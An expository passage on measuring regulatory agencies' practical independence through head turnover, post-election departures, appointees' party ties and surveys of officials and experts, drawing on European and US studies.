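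The calculation also needs a rule for heads still in office. Suppose the invented agency has a seventh head who started a year ago. Counting her single year as a tenure would cut the average to 3.6 years and raise TOR to 0.28, although she may go on to serve a full term. Hanretty and Koop tried to prevent this distortion by including serving heads only if, as printed, TOR does not decrease. That condition would include the short tenures that distort the average, so they presumably meant that average tenure must not decrease. A cleaner method is to divide the number of departures by the number of years observed, which gives 6 ÷ 25, or 0.24, and uses the seventh head's year without treating it as a finished tenure.

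Some central bank researchers also leave out acting governors, who fill a gap for a few months, and count a reappointed governor once. Otherwise, an agency with slow appointments would look as if its heads kept leaving.

The measures agree only moderately. The correlation between TOR and VUL is 0.33, where 1 would mean that they rank the agencies identically. Hanretty and Koop explain that many agencies have a VUL of zero, sometimes because they have seen few changes of government. Among agencies with a VUL above zero, the correlation is 0.56. Hanretty and Koop's measure correlates with Maggetti's share at 0.67, which Hanretty and Koop consider high. The two measures therefore have a little under half of their variation in common (0.67² ≈ 0.45), which is good enough for comparing groups of agencies. For a single agency, it is better to report all the figures.

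### Ordinary reasons for leaving

Hanretty and Koop accept that TOR also reflects non-political influences, including other job offers, the age at which people become agency heads, and habits in a country or sector about how long to stay. They have to assume that these influences are unrelated to political ones. They note in support that a country's typical turnover of company chief executives has almost no correlation with its TOR (−0.08), so TOR probably doesn't reflect national habits about how long bosses stay. Differences between sectors could still distort it, for instance if banks hire from their regulators more often than food companies do.

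British evidence shows how much turnover can occur without political pressure. *What Explains Agency Heads' Length of Tenure?* (Petrovsky, James and colleagues, 2017) follows 247 heads of 129 executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies issue passports, license drivers and pay benefits, among other tasks. About a fifth of the yearly observations concern agencies with a regulatory function. Ministers set the executive agencies' targets, and the agencies have less formal independence than public bodies that answer to their own boards. The heads stayed 4.07 years on average, which corresponds to a TOR of about 0.25, the same as the invented agency's.

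Petrovsky and colleagues estimated that the chance of one of these heads leaving, if still in post, was 44 percent lower in the year after a new party took power than in other years. For an otherwise average head with four years' service, it fell from 14 to 8 percent. The fall came mainly from heads who postponed retirement. Departures should have risen if ministers had been forcing heads out, so the estimate gives no sign that they were. It is imprecise, however, and the period included only two changes of party, in 1997 and 2010.

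The heads who left seem to have followed ordinary career paths. Of the 142 who left during the period, 60 retired, 43 went to the private or non-profit sector and 39 took another public post. Two-thirds of those who had come from outside central government went to the private sector, while half of those who had come from inside it retired.

Heads of agencies that missed unusually many targets also had more than twice the hazard of retiring. This makes TOR harder to interpret, because a responsible minister should replace a poor manager. But ministers approve the targets, so a head who misses them may be incompetent or have different priorities from the minister.

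Petrovsky and colleagues did not try to separate forced departures from voluntary ones, because British governments almost never dismiss an agency head formally. The best-known dismissal, that of Derek Lewis from the Prison Service in 1995, ended a year later in a settlement that recognised it as wrongful. Recording where a departing head goes next is a useful substitute for knowing why she left. A head who leaves mid-term for a better-paid job is less likely to have been forced out than one who leaves with no job to go to, although a government can also arrange a comfortable post for someone it wants to remove.

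These results apply to managers who carry out policy. In English local government, senior managers also help to make policy, and earlier research cited by Petrovsky and colleagues found that more of them left after a change of party control. The head of a regulator that sets prices or blocks mergers probably has more in common with those managers than with the head of a passport office.

### Chance and the six-month window

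VUL seems less open to these objections, since it counts only heads who leave soon after a government takes office. Hanretty argued in earlier work on public broadcasters that every such departure suggests dependence. If the head's term was due to end then, the law may have tied it to the election, or the timing may at least give that impression. If the head left early, the new government may have pushed her out, or she may have felt that it deserved to choose its own head.

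But some heads will leave within six months of a change of government by coincidence. The average TOR in Hanretty and Koop's sample is 0.19, so about 9 percent of six-month periods would contain a departure even if heads left at random. The average VUL is also 0.09. On this rough comparison, the heads of Western European agencies left no more often after a change of government than at any other time, so a VUL of 0.09 is not by itself a sign of political pressure. Politics may still matter a great deal in a few agencies, which the averages would hide. Countries with a stronger rule of law also had lower VUL in the later regression, which chance alone would not produce.

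An assessor can make the same comparison for a single agency, using its VUL and half of its TOR. The invented agency's VUL is 0.40, well above half of its TOR, which is about 0.12. The gap looks suspicious, but with only five changes of government, chance alone would produce two or more departures soon after a change roughly one time in nine. The figures are enough to justify asking why C and E left, but they don't show the reason.

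VUL is also less informative when there have been few changes of government. After only one change, an agency's VUL must be either 0 or 1. Hanretty and Koop count a new government after every election, every change of prime minister and every change in the parties in power, which gives them more events to work with. But a re-elected government has little reason to replace a head it chose itself, so counting its re-election tends to lower VUL.

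Another limit of VUL is that it doesn't reflect why a head left or whether the rest of the board was replaced. Greece's securities regulator had one change of head in five changes of government, which gives a VUL of 0.20. The figure would be the same if the head had simply retired after the 2004 election and the government had kept the rest of the board.

Six months is also an arbitrary limit. If a government needs longer to find a successor, or waits for a convenient moment, the replacement falls outside the window. A longer window includes more of these replacements, but also more departures that fall within it by coincidence. Hanretty and Koop repeated their analysis with nine and twelve months and obtained largely similar results. However, the estimated effect of formal independence was no longer quite significant, even at the 10 percent level, so one of their main findings depends somewhat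 on the choice of window.

### Political exits that escape the count

Some plainly political departures barely affect the figures. Steen Gade, the head of Denmark's environment agency, resigned two years after a centre-right government took office because he believed it wanted to starve environmental policy of money. His resignation came too late to count towards VUL.

Refusals to renew a term are the hardest political replacements to count. Labour won the British election of 1997, but the term of Bridgeman, the Conservative appointee who headed the Office of Fair Trading, ran until 2000, when Labour declined to reappoint him. Hanretty and Koop quote a newspaper report that some observers thought he was not up to the job, while others believed ministers wanted him gone because he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries. VUL does not count a departure three years after an election,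 and Maggetti's share excludes anyone who completes a term. In TOR, the refusal appears only as one term where there might have been two.

An agency may be stronger after its head leaves, even if the departure follows an open quarrel with ministers. Svein Aasmundstad left Norway's financial regulator in May 1992 after a dispute with the agency's board and the finance ministry. The post went to a successor only after parliament had reaffirmed the agency's position as an independent and strengthened supervisor. His exit raises TOR and so counts as a sign of weakness, although parliament's response suggests the opposite.

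For a single agency, the dates help the assessor decide which departures to investigate. The assessor should record when each head's legal term was due to end, what reasons the head and the government gave for the departure, and where the head went next. The successor's party ties also matter, because a government gains little from a vacancy that it fills with a neutral expert.

### The head whom nobody needs to remove

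Agency heads who do whatever ministers want need never lose their jobs. Their agencies have the same low turnover and zero VUL as agencies whose heads are so secure that ministers have stopped trying to influence them. Social scientists call this observational equivalence, which means that two different situations produce the same data. The problem is worst among the agencies with the highest scores, because their heads almost never change. An obedient head who stays for 15 years would bring an agency close to the maximum score.

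Hanretty and Koop reply that few heads stay long enough for this to matter. Following Cukierman, they looked for heads who had served at least 12 years, three times the usual legislative term, and found 26. Of these, 18 led agencies with a VUL of zero, and Hanretty and Koop consider them unlikely to have been subservient. They argue from the biographies of the other eight that those heads were not subservient either.

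The argument about the 18 is evidence against only one kind of subservience, loyalty to a party. A party loyalist would probably lose the post when the other party won, which would push VUL above zero. A head who adapts to each government in turn would survive every election, so one would expect a VUL of zero from an adaptable head as well as from an independent one. Some of the zeros may also come from agencies that saw few changes of government.

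The biographies are better evidence, though Hanretty and Koop describe only three. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, ran Denmark's environmental regulator from 1978 to 1990, mostly under Conservative-led governments. Gordon Borrie led Britain's Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, many of them under the Conservatives, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour. Neither man is likely to have been loyal to the party in power, but their careers don't show what they decided when a minister wanted something.

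The third case does. Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of Sweden's environmental protection agency, successfully opposed the Palme government's plan to dam a river and stayed in office under later conservative governments. His agency has a TOR of 0.07 and a VUL of zero, which gives it a score of about 1.8, near the top of the scale. The high score is right in his case, but the evidence for that is the river. (With a VUL of zero, his agency should belong with the 18, which leaves only two biographies for the other eight heads.)

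The reply also covers only 26 of 321 heads. A head who goes along with ministers for six years and then retires on schedule also lowers TOR, but the check excludes her because of its 12-year minimum.

There is some direct evidence that heads adapt. A notice in the University of Bergen's *News archive for Department of Government* describes research finding that agency leaders who stay in office after a change in the party in power reorient their partisan identity, on average, in response. A change in political identity need not change their decisions, and the average may hide many leaders who did not change at all. But these leaders count as independent under TOR and VUL, so the finding makes it harder to assume that low turnover always indicates independence.

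High turnover, especially soon after elections, is stronger evidence of dependence than low turnover is of independence. To show that an agency with long-serving heads is independent, researchers have to look at how it makes decisions.

### Departures below the top

A new government can also leave the head in place and change the officials who do the work. Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker studied this in the United States in a 2015 working paper, *Controlling Agency Choke Points*. Presidential staff call a post a "choke point" if its holder can speed up, slow down or redirect a policy. Career civil servants fill many of these posts, and a president cannot lawfully dismiss those civil servants over a political disagreement.

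Twice a year, federal agencies submit a list of the rules they are preparing, with a contact person for each. Doherty and colleagues used the lists to follow 866 career officials who were lead contacts on 957 major rules between 1995 and 2013. Major rules are mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. The researchers counted a departure when another name replaced an official's before the rule was finished. They found departures in 392 of the 1,338 pairings of an official with a rule.

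In an ordinary six-month period, an official had about an 8 percent chance of leaving an unfinished rule. The chance rose to 10 percent during the first term of a president from a different party than the last, and to 20 percent for officials whose campaign donations identified them as supporters of the other party. The 20 percent figure comes from a small group, since those donors make up only about 4 percent of the observations. The study period also had only two changes of party, in 2001 and 2009, and Doherty and colleagues advise caution about effects that vary only from year to year.

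Officials also left before the government changed. Departures rose in election years when the sitting president was unpopular and fell when the president was popular. In the year before Barack Obama took office, 10 percent of lead contacts left before their rules were finished, compared with 7 percent in his first year. VUL counts departures only from the day a new government arrives, so it would have missed the larger group. The same may be true of agency heads who expect an unfriendly government. An assessor could also count departures in the six months before each election, but this would include more that are unrelated to the change of government.

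Better-paid jobs elsewhere also drew people away. A typical rise in private-sector wage growth raised the hazard of departure by 20 to 30 percent, which is about half the effect of a change of party, or slightly more. As with agency heads, it is impossible to tell from the data who left willingly.

Of the officials who left before their rule was finished, and whose later careers Doherty and colleagues could trace, only eight left government. The rest moved to other government work. Some presumably wanted to, but administrations have also long used reassignment to get around civil service protection. A manual that circulated in the Nixon administration recommended giving unwelcome officials jobs with constant travel or in a distant city, or reorganising their offices around them. An official who is moved off a rule this way keeps her grade and salary, and the head of the agency may stay the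 same, in which case neither TOR nor VUL would change.

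## Checking the party ties of those appointed

Departure dates show when an agency's top post fell vacant, but not whether the government filled it with an ally. Researchers therefore also count the agency heads and board members who have documented ties to a political party.

### Why a minister would want an ally

Suppose a minister wants electricity to cost €45 per megawatt-hour. A neutral expert in charge of the regulator would set the price at €55, and a party colleague would set it at €47. If the minister can overrule the regulator or dismiss its head, the price will end up near €45 whoever has the job. If the law prohibits both, the choice of head changes the price by €8 per megawatt-hour, and the minister can make that choice only when the post is vacant.

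Scholars of delegation have long argued that politicians give more freedom to officials who share their goals, which is known as the ally principle. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) reverses this reasoning, arguing that politicians have more reason to appoint someone who shares their views when the statute already gives the official a lot of freedom. They can't do this too openly, because investors who see a party loyalist in charge will stop believing the promise that the agency was meant to protect. But a government might still combine strong legal independence with a friendly head.

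Legal independence could also deter such appointments. If parliament, a court or the agency itself has a say in the appointment, a minister will find it harder to install a loyalist. Politicians may also take a protective statute as a signal not to interfere, since they would lose credibility and the chance to blame the agency if they did. The political scientist Mark Thatcher suggested this might explain why he found little large-scale politicisation of regulators in four large European economies, though he did not test whether legal independence was the cause.

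Evidence from Chile gives some support to the first of these arguments. Pardow (2018), in *¿Técnicos o políticos?*, reports better results for appointments run by the Supreme Court, the competition tribunal or the central bank, or confirmed by the Senate. A parliamentary vote is a weaker check, though, when the government has a majority.

### How to code a party tie

Ennser-Jedenastik started from the agencies Gilardi had scored, in the same seven sectors, and added a few newer ones. From more than 1,100 annual reports and hundreds of press releases, he identified 786 people appointed in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. They were chief executives, their deputies and members of boards that run an agency. He then looked for each person's career history in official documents, biographical databases, media archives and networking sites such as LinkedIn. Any one of five facts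 counted as a party tie:

- having held public or party office, for example as a minister, member of parliament or party leader
- having stood for election as a party's candidate
- having worked as an aide to party politicians, for example in a minister's private office
- being a member of a party
- being "close to a party" according to media reports.

The last criterion is the least objective, but only a handful of cases depended on it, and recoding them as having no tie did not change the results. Two Austrian examples in scilog, the Austrian Science Fund's online magazine, illustrate the criterion on aides. Theodor Thanner had worked for several ministers from the Austrian People's Party before he became head of the competition authority. Heinrich Traumüller had been chief of staff to the minister Karl-Heinz Grasser before he became chairman of the financial regulator.

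Ennser-Jedenastik counted a tie as politicisation only if the person's party was in government at the time of the appointment. He put former opposition politicians in the comparison group with people who had no party ties. These politicians made up about 9 percent of the group, and leaving them out did not change his conclusions.

He measured legal protection by averaging only two parts of Gilardi's index, those on the agency's head and its board, and multiplying the result by 100. This leaves out the troublesome question on powers. The hypothetical electricity regulator from the scoring table would get 79, well within the most independent fifth of the sample, which starts at 64.

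### More protection, more party appointees

The share of appointees with ties to a governing party was 14 percent in the least independent fifth, 20, 22 and 21 percent in the next three, and 35 percent in the most independent fifth. Most of the rise is at the two ends, especially the top.

Countries differ even more. Half of Austria's 18 appointees had ties to a governing party, while none in Denmark or Finland did. To separate these national differences from the effect of the statute, Ennser-Jedenastik estimated a statistical model for the 684 appointees with complete data. The model controls for the agency's size and age, the type of post, the number of veto players, the rule of law and the year. One version also controls for differences between countries, and the other for those between sectors.

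In both versions, each extra point of legal independence raises the odds of appointing a government ally by about 3 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The effect compounds, so 20 extra points raise the odds by about 80 percent. Across the full range of scores (0 to 87), the estimated probability rises from 3 percent to 26 percent in the version with countries and 28 percent in the version with sectors. The 3 percent is lower than the 14 percent in the raw data because it applies to a deputy's post or a board seat in an otherwise typical agency.

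The odds of appointing a government ally were also 2.7 to 3 times higher for chief executives than for other top posts. If a board seat had a 10 percent chance of going to an ally, the chief executive's post in the same agency would have a nearly 25 percent chance. Ennser-Jedenastik reads this as a sign that politicians place allies where they expect the most control. For the same reason, he expected large agencies to attract more party appointees, but he found no clear effect of staff numbers.

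### Protection once in office

In an earlier study, *Credibility vs. Control* (2015), Ennser-Jedenastik followed about 300 people who headed 100 agencies between 2000 and 2013. He counted every exit as a removal unless the head died, fell ill, reached a term or age limit, or moved to a higher office, so his removals include some heads who left willingly for another job.

In an agency with average legal protection, a head with ties to an opposition party was 3.8 times as likely to leave one year into the job as a head with no party ties. The ratio was 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three, and the difference disappeared after about four and a half years. At one year, heads with opposition ties were more likely to leave only in agencies scoring below 49 for legal protection. Heads with ties to a governing party were no less likely to leave than those with no party ties, so governments seem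 to have removed opponents more than they protected allies.

These estimates are based on only 32 heads with opposition ties in the affected agencies after one year, and 15 after three. In a simpler model with a single opposition effect for all agencies and years, the effect was no longer significant after controlling for sector, rule of law and personal background. The finding therefore depends on allowing the penalty to vary with legal protection and time, which is reasonable but requires estimating more effects from a small group.

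The two studies are compatible because one concerns appointments and the other removals. Suppose a left-wing government appoints one of its former members of parliament to head a well-protected regulator for six years, and the right wins an election two years later. The new government cannot remove her, so she serves her remaining four years with ties to the opposition. When her term ends, the right appoints one of its own. The agency has a party-affiliated head throughout, but its VUL is zero because there are no political removals.

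At a poorly protected regulator, the left might not have appointed an ally, since it could have given instructions to a neutral head. If it had appointed the former politician anyway, the right could have replaced her within months.

A protected regulator allied with the old government may help the investor with the power station by holding the new government to the old price, as a commitment is supposed to do. She is a much weaker check on the government that chose her. If one party governs long enough to fill every seat, as in the packed boards of Hungary and Poland, the protection works entirely in that party's favour.

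However, the earlier study found no clear link between agency heads' party ties and their agencies' legal independence at the time of appointment. The share of heads with ties to a governing party was 20 percent in the least independent third of agencies, 29 percent in the middle third and 23 percent in the most independent third. Ennser-Jedenastik concluded that governments were not using appointments on a large scale to make up for lost control, nearly the opposite of what he wrote a year later.

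The later study covers more years, and it has more than twice as many people because it includes deputies and board members. Dividing the sample into thirds may also have hidden a rise concentrated in the top fifth. But if the motive for party appointments is control, their link with legal protection should be at least as strong among heads as among board members, and there is little sign of that in the earlier figures. The evidence that legal protection attracts party appointees is therefore stronger for agencies' leadership as a whole than for their heads.

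### Who was vulnerable in Spain

*Anàlisi de les dimensions partidista i territorial en la independència* (Fernández Marín, Bianculli and Jordana, 2011) reconstructs the careers of 519 board members who served 669 terms in 24 national and regional agencies in Spain. The typical member had a degree in law or economics. Many also had fairly close ties to politicians and parties. The researchers attribute this partly to the executive making most appointments with little parliamentary scrutiny.

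In *Are regulatory agencies independent in practice?*, Fernández‐i‐Marín, Jordana and Bianculli (2016) also examined which board members lost their seats when politics changed between 1979 and 2010. Members with a background in public administration were more vulnerable than those with political ties. The rules of appointment also affected their vulnerability.

The Spanish study compares people with political ties to career administrators, while Ennser-Jedenastik compares people tied to the government with people tied to the opposition, so this result need not contradict the penalty for opposition ties. Perhaps the Spanish parties left each other's appointees in place, or perhaps civil servants gave up their seats more readily because they had a ministry to return to. Either way, an assessor should not assume that a board of non-party officials is harder to dislodge than a board of politicians.

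Spain has since changed its rules. According to a 2016 OECD paper, the economy minister proposes members of the country's merged regulator for staggered, non-renewable six-year terms, and a parliamentary committee can veto a candidate by absolute majority. The paper describes this as the first parliamentary control of its kind in Spain.

The merger that created this regulator also removed members of the old ones before their terms had ended. Pico (2017) recounts the resulting case before the EU's Court of Justice. One of the court's advisers, Advocate General Bot, thought Spain could have met the EU's independence requirement by letting the presidents serve out their terms and replacing the other members gradually. Ennser-Jedenastik mentions mergers as one way to get around an agency head's protection from dismissal, though he notes that governments in his sample very rarely abolished an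 agency.

### What a party tie is evidence of

Ennser-Jedenastik accepts that public records will never reveal every party tie, but argues that people who keep their affiliation quiet are probably less close to their party than career politicians are. He also checked his country figures against a separate index of party patronage and found a correlation of 0.71.

That check is reassuring about the differences between countries but less so about the link with legal independence, because ties may be easier to find in some agencies than in others. If highly independent agencies publish fuller biographies or attract more press coverage, researchers will find more ties there even if the true share of appointees with ties is the same everywhere. They should then find more opposition ties there too. In the earlier study, 9 percent of heads in the least independent third of agencies had opposition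 ties, compared with 15 percent in the most independent third. The difference is too small to prove anything, but it is a reason to record how much biographical information was available for each person.

The cause could also run the other way. A country where parties routinely hand out public jobs has more need to reassure investors, so it may write stronger protection into its statutes. Ennser-Jedenastik replies that the link also holds between agencies within the same country, and that more than 60 percent of the variation in party patronage is between countries. This deals with much of the problem, but a government could still give the strongest protection to the agencies it plans to fill with allies, so that its successors cannot remove those allies.

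Portugal is a useful test because legal independence there varied between agencies and over time. Coroado and Magalhães (2023), in *Rules or legacies?*, studied the careers of 152 appointees to 11 Portuguese regulators over three decades. They found that differences in formal independence had little bearing on how often people moved between regulation, politics and industry. This suggests that Ennser-Jedenastik's result may not hold in every country, but does not refute it, because the Portuguese study used a smaller sample and measured a broader outcome than ties to the governing party.

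Even if protected agencies do attract party appointees, parties may be using the posts as rewards (patronage) rather than as a means of control. Agency posts may be easier to hand out than ministry jobs, and the public may notice less. Ennser-Jedenastik responds by citing a study of 15 European democracies by Kopecký, Mair and Spirova, which found that parties now use appointments mainly to control a fragmented public sector. His own data cannot separate the two motives in individual agencies. The higher odds for chief executives fit both, since the most powerful job is usually also the most attractive reward.

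A party tie also does not show how an appointee decides. In December 2006 Portugal's socialist government limited the rise in electricity network charges to 6 percent, overruling the energy regulator, which had proposed up to 16 percent. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest. Two weeks later the government replaced him with Vítor Santos, an economics professor who had been a junior minister in earlier socialist governments. The timing makes his party tie stronger evidence of a political appointment than it would be after a routine retirement. But Santos may have had his own views on network charges, and the appointment does not show whether he ever gave way to a minister.

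An appointee who already agrees with the government may never need to give way to it. Under Hanretty and Koop's definition, she is independent if she follows her own convictions, even if her decisions are exactly what the minister wanted. Assessors can tell whether she is following her convictions or deferring to the minister when she and the minister disagree, which happens most often after the minister's party changes its policy or loses office. An assessor who finds that an agency head has party ties should therefore compare her decisions before and after such a change.

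## Asking experts and agency staff

The head of an agency may give in to a minister after a phone call, or even without one, and staff may shelve an inquiry because they expect the head to reject it. Departure dates and biographies don't show this, so researchers also ask experts and agency staff, who may know about it.

Researchers can ask an agency's managers, its lower-level officials or outside experts how independent it is in practice. The agency's head hears from the minister directly, but she has the most to lose by admitting that she gave in to pressure. Her staff may see a draft decision change without learning why. Outsiders such as academics and lawyers have less to hide, but they usually hear about interference second-hand.

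### What agency heads report

Many surveys of managers take their questions from COBRA, a network of public administration researchers that began in 2001. *Autonomy and Control of State Agencies* (Verhoest, Roness and colleagues, 2010) uses data from such surveys on 226 agencies in Norway, Ireland and Flanders. Hanretty and Koop summarise its results as showing that an agency's structural design, size and political salience all matter for its actual independence, as does the country's administrative tradition.

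*Autonomy of State Agencies* (Hansen, Niklasson and colleagues, 2012), a preliminary conference paper, gives the wording for a survey of 677 agencies in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Two questions about policy ask who decides on the agency's tasks and who chooses its policy instruments. An answer scores 0 if the ministry takes most of these decisions, 0.33 if the ministry decides after consulting the agency, 0.66 if the agency decides after consulting the ministry or within its conditions, and 1 if the agency decides with at most minor restrictions. Four yes-or-no questions about money ask, for example, whether the agency can take out loans or move funds from one year to the next.

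Agencies reported average autonomy of 0.85 over policy and 0.47 over money. Swedish agencies reported the most autonomy, while Norwegian agencies reported the least over money and Finnish agencies the least over policy. Agencies with regulatory tasks reported less autonomy over money than those providing general services.

These questions cover who has the authority to decide, which is only part of actual independence, and the one about loans is close to a question about what the law permits. A head who is free to choose her instruments but always chooses the ones the minister likes still scores 1. A COBRA score can show that a ministry routinely takes decisions the statute gives to the agency, but it misses a head who defers without being asked.

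Bach, Verhoest and Wynen, in *The Interaction of Administrative Tradition and Organisational Characteristics*, prefer to ask managers about their control over hiring, promotion and pay, because interfering with staff is a typical way to control an agency. They compared answers from 10 European countries and found that managers' control over staff depended more on the agency's legal type in countries with a uniform style of public administration than in Scandinavia, where governments delegate less uniformly.

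### What officials further down report

Norwegian researchers have surveyed the country's central administration every ten years since 1976. *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Egeberg and Trondal 2009) uses the surveys of 1986, 1996 and 2006. In 2006 the agency questionnaire went to every third official who had served at least a year and held a post that usually requires a degree. The researchers received answers from 1,452 agency officials, a response rate of 59 percent, and from 1,874 ministry officials.

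In the questionnaire, officials rated how important various signals and considerations were in their work. The table shows the percentage who rated signals from the cabinet, minister or state secretary very or fairly important.

| Officials | 1986 | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ministries | 90 | 89 | 89 |
| In agencies | 53 | 58 | 67 |
| In agencies whose work overlaps with a ministry unit | 68 | 71 | 72 |
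| In agencies without such an overlap | 40 | 43 | 47 |

The gap between agencies and ministries remained when Egeberg and Trondal controlled for officials' rank, their involvement in drafting laws and the amount of public debate in their field. Professional considerations mattered to nearly all officials in both. An assessor can also check a ministry's organisation chart for units that overlap with the agency's work. A ministry with its own energy pricing unit, for example, is better equipped to second-guess the energy regulator.

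Egeberg and Trondal think that growing public debate probably explains why agency officials paid more attention to political signals in 2006 than in 1986. The share of officials reporting much debate in their field grew from 29 to 46 percent. But attention to political signals also rose within both groups, from 67 to 77 percent where debate was intense and from 47 to 64 percent where it was not. On these figures, the growth in debate accounts for only about 3 points of the 14-point rise in attention.

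The answers also depend on respondents' seniority. In 2006, 73 percent of senior agency officials called political signals important, compared with 62 percent of junior ones. Surveying only agency heads would probably make the same agencies look more attentive to ministers.

Unlike the COBRA questions, this question can capture deference that officials show without being told to. It also captures much lawful behaviour, because Norwegian ministers normally remain responsible for what agencies do, and an official may be following a published instruction. The same answer would be more worrying from staff at a regulator whose statute forbids such instructions.

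### What outside experts know

Outsiders are most useful on matters that people in a sector discuss among themselves, such as who got a job and why. For *Political influence on public appointments in the Netherlands*, van Thiel (2009) interviewed 47 experts on nine policy sectors as part of a study of party patronage in fourteen European countries. The interviews were anonymous, and van Thiel credits the respondents' frankness for making the study possible.

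An expert survey can also cover several regulators at once. *Measuring independence* (Irion and Ledger, 2013) describes a study by Hanretty, Larouche and Reindl that asked other regulators, regulated firms and academics to judge the quality of regulators in five countries. After correcting for various biases, the researchers found that formal independence, accountability and perceived quality were positively associated with one another. However, experts who believe that independent regulators do better work may have rated them higher for that reason.

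### Scoring the risk of influence on media regulators

Irion and Ledger's main subject is a tool that puts legal and practical questions side by side. A research consortium developed it for the European Commission in a study known as INDIREG, which examined the regulators of television and other audiovisual media. The tool scores how well each arrangement protects a regulator from outside influence, especially from politicians and industry. It has 42 questions on the law and 36 on practice, under five headings:

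- status and powers
- financial autonomy
- autonomy of decision-makers
- knowledge
- accountability and transparency.

The points under each heading add up to 100 for law and 100 for practice. The researchers set the weights by their own judgement, much as Cukierman and his colleagues did for central banks. The results are shown in a chart with two outlines, one for law and one for practice, rather than as a single score.

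This makes the tool more sensitive than Gilardi's index to a change in the dismissal rules. Under the heading on decision-makers, a law gets 13 points if it allows dismissal only on listed, objective grounds, and none if it lists no grounds. A ban on dismissing the whole board adds another 13. If an amendment lets ministers dismiss everyone at will, the regulator can lose 26 of the 100 points under that heading. The same amendment lowered the invented electricity regulator's score on Gilardi's index by only 0.04. Averaging the five INDIREG headings would shrink the loss to about 0.05, so the tool is more sensitive mainly because it keeps the headings separate.

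The practice questions on decision-makers cover events of the past five years that departure counts measure poorly. A regulator loses 25 points for the dismissal of a board member without objective grounds, 25 for the early replacement of the whole board and 19 for a member's resignation over a political conflict. It also loses 19 if the board mirrors the political majority and 12 if the appointer passed over the official nominee. An assessor applying these questions to Greece's securities regulator in 2005 would have deducted at least 25 points for the replacement of the board, which VUL treats like any other change of head.

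Other questions are matters of opinion. The question of whether the budget is sufficient carries 40 of the 100 points for financial autonomy in practice, and regulators have a reason to answer no if a finance ministry might read their response. Irion and Ledger accept that different people will reach different results for the same regulator, and they recommend that a panel with varied interests complete the questionnaire together.

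The researchers tried the tool in eight countries and discussed striking results by telephone with three or four additional experts in each. In Britain the tool flagged the media regulator Ofcom because a minister appoints its board members. The experts agreed that this was not a real concern because British rules require appointment on merit. They may well be right, but those rules are part of the formal framework, and checking the appointees' party ties would better test whether ministers follow them. In most of the eight countries, regulators had more protection in law than in practice, though some acted more independently than their statutes suggested.

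A survey of European media regulators in 2013 received 16 replies. Twelve of the regulators had applied the tool to themselves, and none knew of an outsider applying it to a regulator. Several had used the INDIREG results to argue against possible future intrusions on their independence. That is a good use of the study, but it gives regulators a reason to slant their answers.

### Legal duties and practice in 49 regulators

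Maman, Jordana and colleagues separate law from practice more strictly in *Assessing the Democratic Deficit of Regulatory Authorities*, a conference paper on work in progress. Their database covers 49 regulators of finance, food safety and data protection in nine countries and at EU level, as they were in 2021 and 2022. Coders took legal duties from statutes. They assessed practice by looking at websites and by interviewing officials or emailing them the questions. For example, a regulator might have a legal duty to publish its organisational structure, and the coder would check whether it was online.

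The database's practice scores, however, cover transparency, public participation, accountability and the inclusion of different groups. It records political independence only as a formal feature, so it cannot show whether ministers informally pressure an agency. An assessor could still borrow its design by recording each clause that protects independence alongside evidence of whether people follow it.

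Only 23 of the 49 regulators answered the questions on participation and accountability. Many of the others received a score of 0 on those two measures, which is the scale's average, so they look like typical regulators. The paper's finding that Belgian, Danish and EU regulators are less accountable in practice than their legal duties require may therefore be unreliable. The website evidence is more reliable because collecting it doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to an interview.

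### Flattery, reputation and silence

Managers have reasons to describe their agencies as independent, because independence reflects well on them and protects the agency's standing with courts and investors. They can easily exaggerate when answering a broad question such as "How independent is your agency?" It is better to ask about specific events, as in "In the past year, did anyone in the ministry ask you to change, delay or drop a decision?", because a manager would have to lie to hide such a request. A second question can ask whether the agency dropped a case because of how the ministry might react. It also helps to describe the survey as one about governance, as Hanretty and Koop did, and to put the same questions to junior staff.

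Experts are more likely to go wrong by inferring independence from other things. An academic who knows little about Denmark's food regulator may assume it is independent because Denmark has a good reputation. Another may call a regulator captured or independent depending on whether he agrees with its merger decisions. Researchers can limit this by asking for a specific event that supports each rating, letting experts answer "don't know", and choosing experts from firms, consumer groups and different political camps. If the ratings change when experts must name an event, the earlier ones mostly reflected reputation.

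Fear leads some people not to answer, which can distort a survey more than a few dishonest answers. Suppose ministers interfere with 30 of a country's 100 agencies. If 30 percent of the heads of those agencies respond and 60 percent of the other heads do, the researchers receive 51 answers, nine of them from agencies with interference. Even if every answer is honest, the survey shows interference at 18 percent of agencies instead of 30. Response rates near one half are common. The rate was 45 percent in a 2017 survey of the leaders of 1,096 agencies in seven countries, according to *10 lessons about the governance of agencies from 7 countries* (2020).

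Anonymity reduces the fear, but an official in an agency of 40 people may doubt that their answers will stay anonymous. Researchers can instead design the question so that no answer reveals what any one person did. They show half the staff a list of four ordinary work experiences and ask how many apply, without asking which. The other half see the same list plus "I changed a decision after pressure from the ministry". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20 percent of staff have changed a decision under such pressure. The method needs many respondents, so it suits a survey of a whole civil service better than one of a single regulator.

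People who have already left are also missing. After a purge, the officials who resisted the ministry work elsewhere and never receive the questionnaire.

### When raters use different scales

Questions may also mean different things in different countries. *A survey of the German non ministerial federal administration* (2016) reports that the COBRA questions only partly captured the features of German agencies. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the four Nordic surveys defined state agencies somewhat differently, and that the Norwegian survey took place about five years before the others. However, Yesilkagit and van Thiel (2012), in *Autonomous Agencies and Perceptions of Stakeholder Influence in Parliamentary Democracies*, found that Dutch agency officials sort those with power over them into the same categories as American officials do.

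People who understand a question in the same way may still have different standards for what counts as independent. Anchoring vignettes are short invented cases that everyone rates on the same scale as their own agency. For example, two managers might rate their agencies from 1 (not independent) to 5 (fully independent) and also rate two invented regulators. At the minister's request, regulator P postponed an announcement until after an election and regulator Q reversed a decision.

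| | Own agency | Regulator P | Regulator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager in country A | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Manager in country B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

B's agency is more independent than A's when both are compared with the same two regulators, one that delays for the minister and one that gives in completely. B's manager places his agency above both, while A's manager places hers between them. A's agency has the higher raw score because its manager rates leniently.

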